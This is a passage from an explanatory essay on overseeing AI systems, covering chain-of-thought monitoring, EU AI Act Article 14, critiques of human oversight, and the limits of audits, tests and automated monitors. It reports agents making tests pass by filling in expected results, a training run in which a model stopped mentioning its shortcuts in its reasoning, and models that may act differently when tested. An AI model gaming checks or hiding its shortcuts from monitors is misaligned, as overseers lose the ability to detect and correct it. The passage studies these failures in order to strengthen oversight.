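Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers something that a human liar never provides. A programming agent might write that it can't solve the problem but could make the tests pass by filling in the expected results. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that an automated monitor that could read such reasoning caught far more of these shortcuts than a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and final answers. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning.)

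This works only while the model keeps writing such things down. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

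Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model would have mentioned 89 of them before and 80 afterward, so the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. An overseer who counted mentioned shortcuts would think the problem had improved when it had become worse. Counting suspicious words would make the improvement look much larger. Those words fell more steeply, perhaps because the model also used fewer of them for each shortcut it mentioned.

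This could happen without the model planning to conceal anything. If reasoning that mentions a shortcut earns less reward than reasoning that omits it, training favors the omission, whether or not the model stops taking the shortcut. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty was responsible. This is one small run, and the increase in shortcuts may have had other causes.

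*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy preserves that reasoning as evidence, but the evidence is incomplete. Even when training began, the model in this run did not mention one in nine of the shortcuts it took.

### Oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for screening job applicants and deciding who gets welfare benefits. Providers must design and supply these systems so that overseers can understand what a system can and cannot do, watch for signs that it is malfunctioning, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical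 features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

These rules apply to few of the overseers described so far, because programming agents and shopping assistants like the bookseller's are not normally high-risk systems.

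In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He argued that requiring human oversight makes matters worse, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the assurance that someone will catch its mistakes. When mistakes get through, the blame falls on the employee overseeing the algorithm rather than on the agency that bought it or the company that built it.

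*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment that supports Green's concern. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score did not make more accurate decisions than before, and in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. But people do not always defer. The same work mentions a study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. This is a different problem for Article 14, because an overseer who ignores a system does not correct its mistakes.

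Defenders of human oversight can reply that much of the pessimistic evidence comes from untrained people with nothing at stake, while Article 14 is about competent staff doing their own jobs. The survey of automation bias partly supports this reply, but the radiologists' results count against it. Defenders can also point out that an overseer with the authority to reverse a decision can hear an appeal from a rejected applicant, who often knows exactly what the system got wrong. The appeal can help even if the overseer would not have noticed the error unaided.

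Article 14 requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but this may not be enough, since people who know about a bias can still show it. In the trials with the animated dog, people who had been briefed on manipulation still flagged few of the manipulative messages.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is justified and that research supports the kind of oversight they plan, and to submit this case to public review. The proposal does not remove people from these decisions, and it is compatible with Article 14. Merely requiring someone to be present does not show how often they catch mistakes or wrongly reject sound decisions. To measure both, an agency could plant known mistakes among its reviewers' ordinary cases, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and publish the two rates.

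### Records, tests and monitors

Overseers can avoid relying on impressions by checking a system's statements against evidence it did not produce. An auditor of the bookseller's assistant could read its instructions and the contract with the publisher, and might learn within minutes whether it had a hidden agenda. But records contain only what somebody wrote down, so the auditor would not find a preference that the assistant had acquired in training. If the system writes its own reports, checking its answers against them adds little. A system's written reasoning has the same weakness, as the Google result shows.

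Auditors can use independent tests to find a preference that no document mentions. Unlike the customer, an auditor can rerun the same requests with a different book sponsored and compare the recommendations. If the difference were as large as the one Salvi and colleagues found between their persuasive and neutral chatbots, it would be more than five times its standard error with 100 conversations of each kind. The auditor could then detect the steering with near certainty, even if nobody who read the conversations noticed it.

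Tests cover only what the tester thinks of. The wrong programs in the study by Wen and colleagues passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote but failed the fuller set supplied with each problem. A system may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested, so the best tests look like ordinary use. Rare behavior is also harder to find. If an assistant steered one conversation in a thousand, an auditor who sampled 100 would have less than a 10% chance of including one of them.

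Automated monitors can read everything and don't get tired, so they are most useful where people are weakest. But they can fail on problems unlike those their developers prepared them for. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3 out of 100 at recognizing flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On Wen and colleagues' own models, whose misleading behavior nobody had intended, it did little better than guessing. Anthropic's check missed 12% of a set of artificial attacks designed to defeat it, and still missed 7% after improvements. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes.

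A monitor's warnings are also useful only if someone acts on them. People tended to doubt an AI lie detector's accusations, while the radiologists trusted their supposed AI too much. In both situations, an overseer needs a record of how often the monitor has been right in similar cases. Building that record requires checking cases, including a sample of those in which the monitor raised no alarm.
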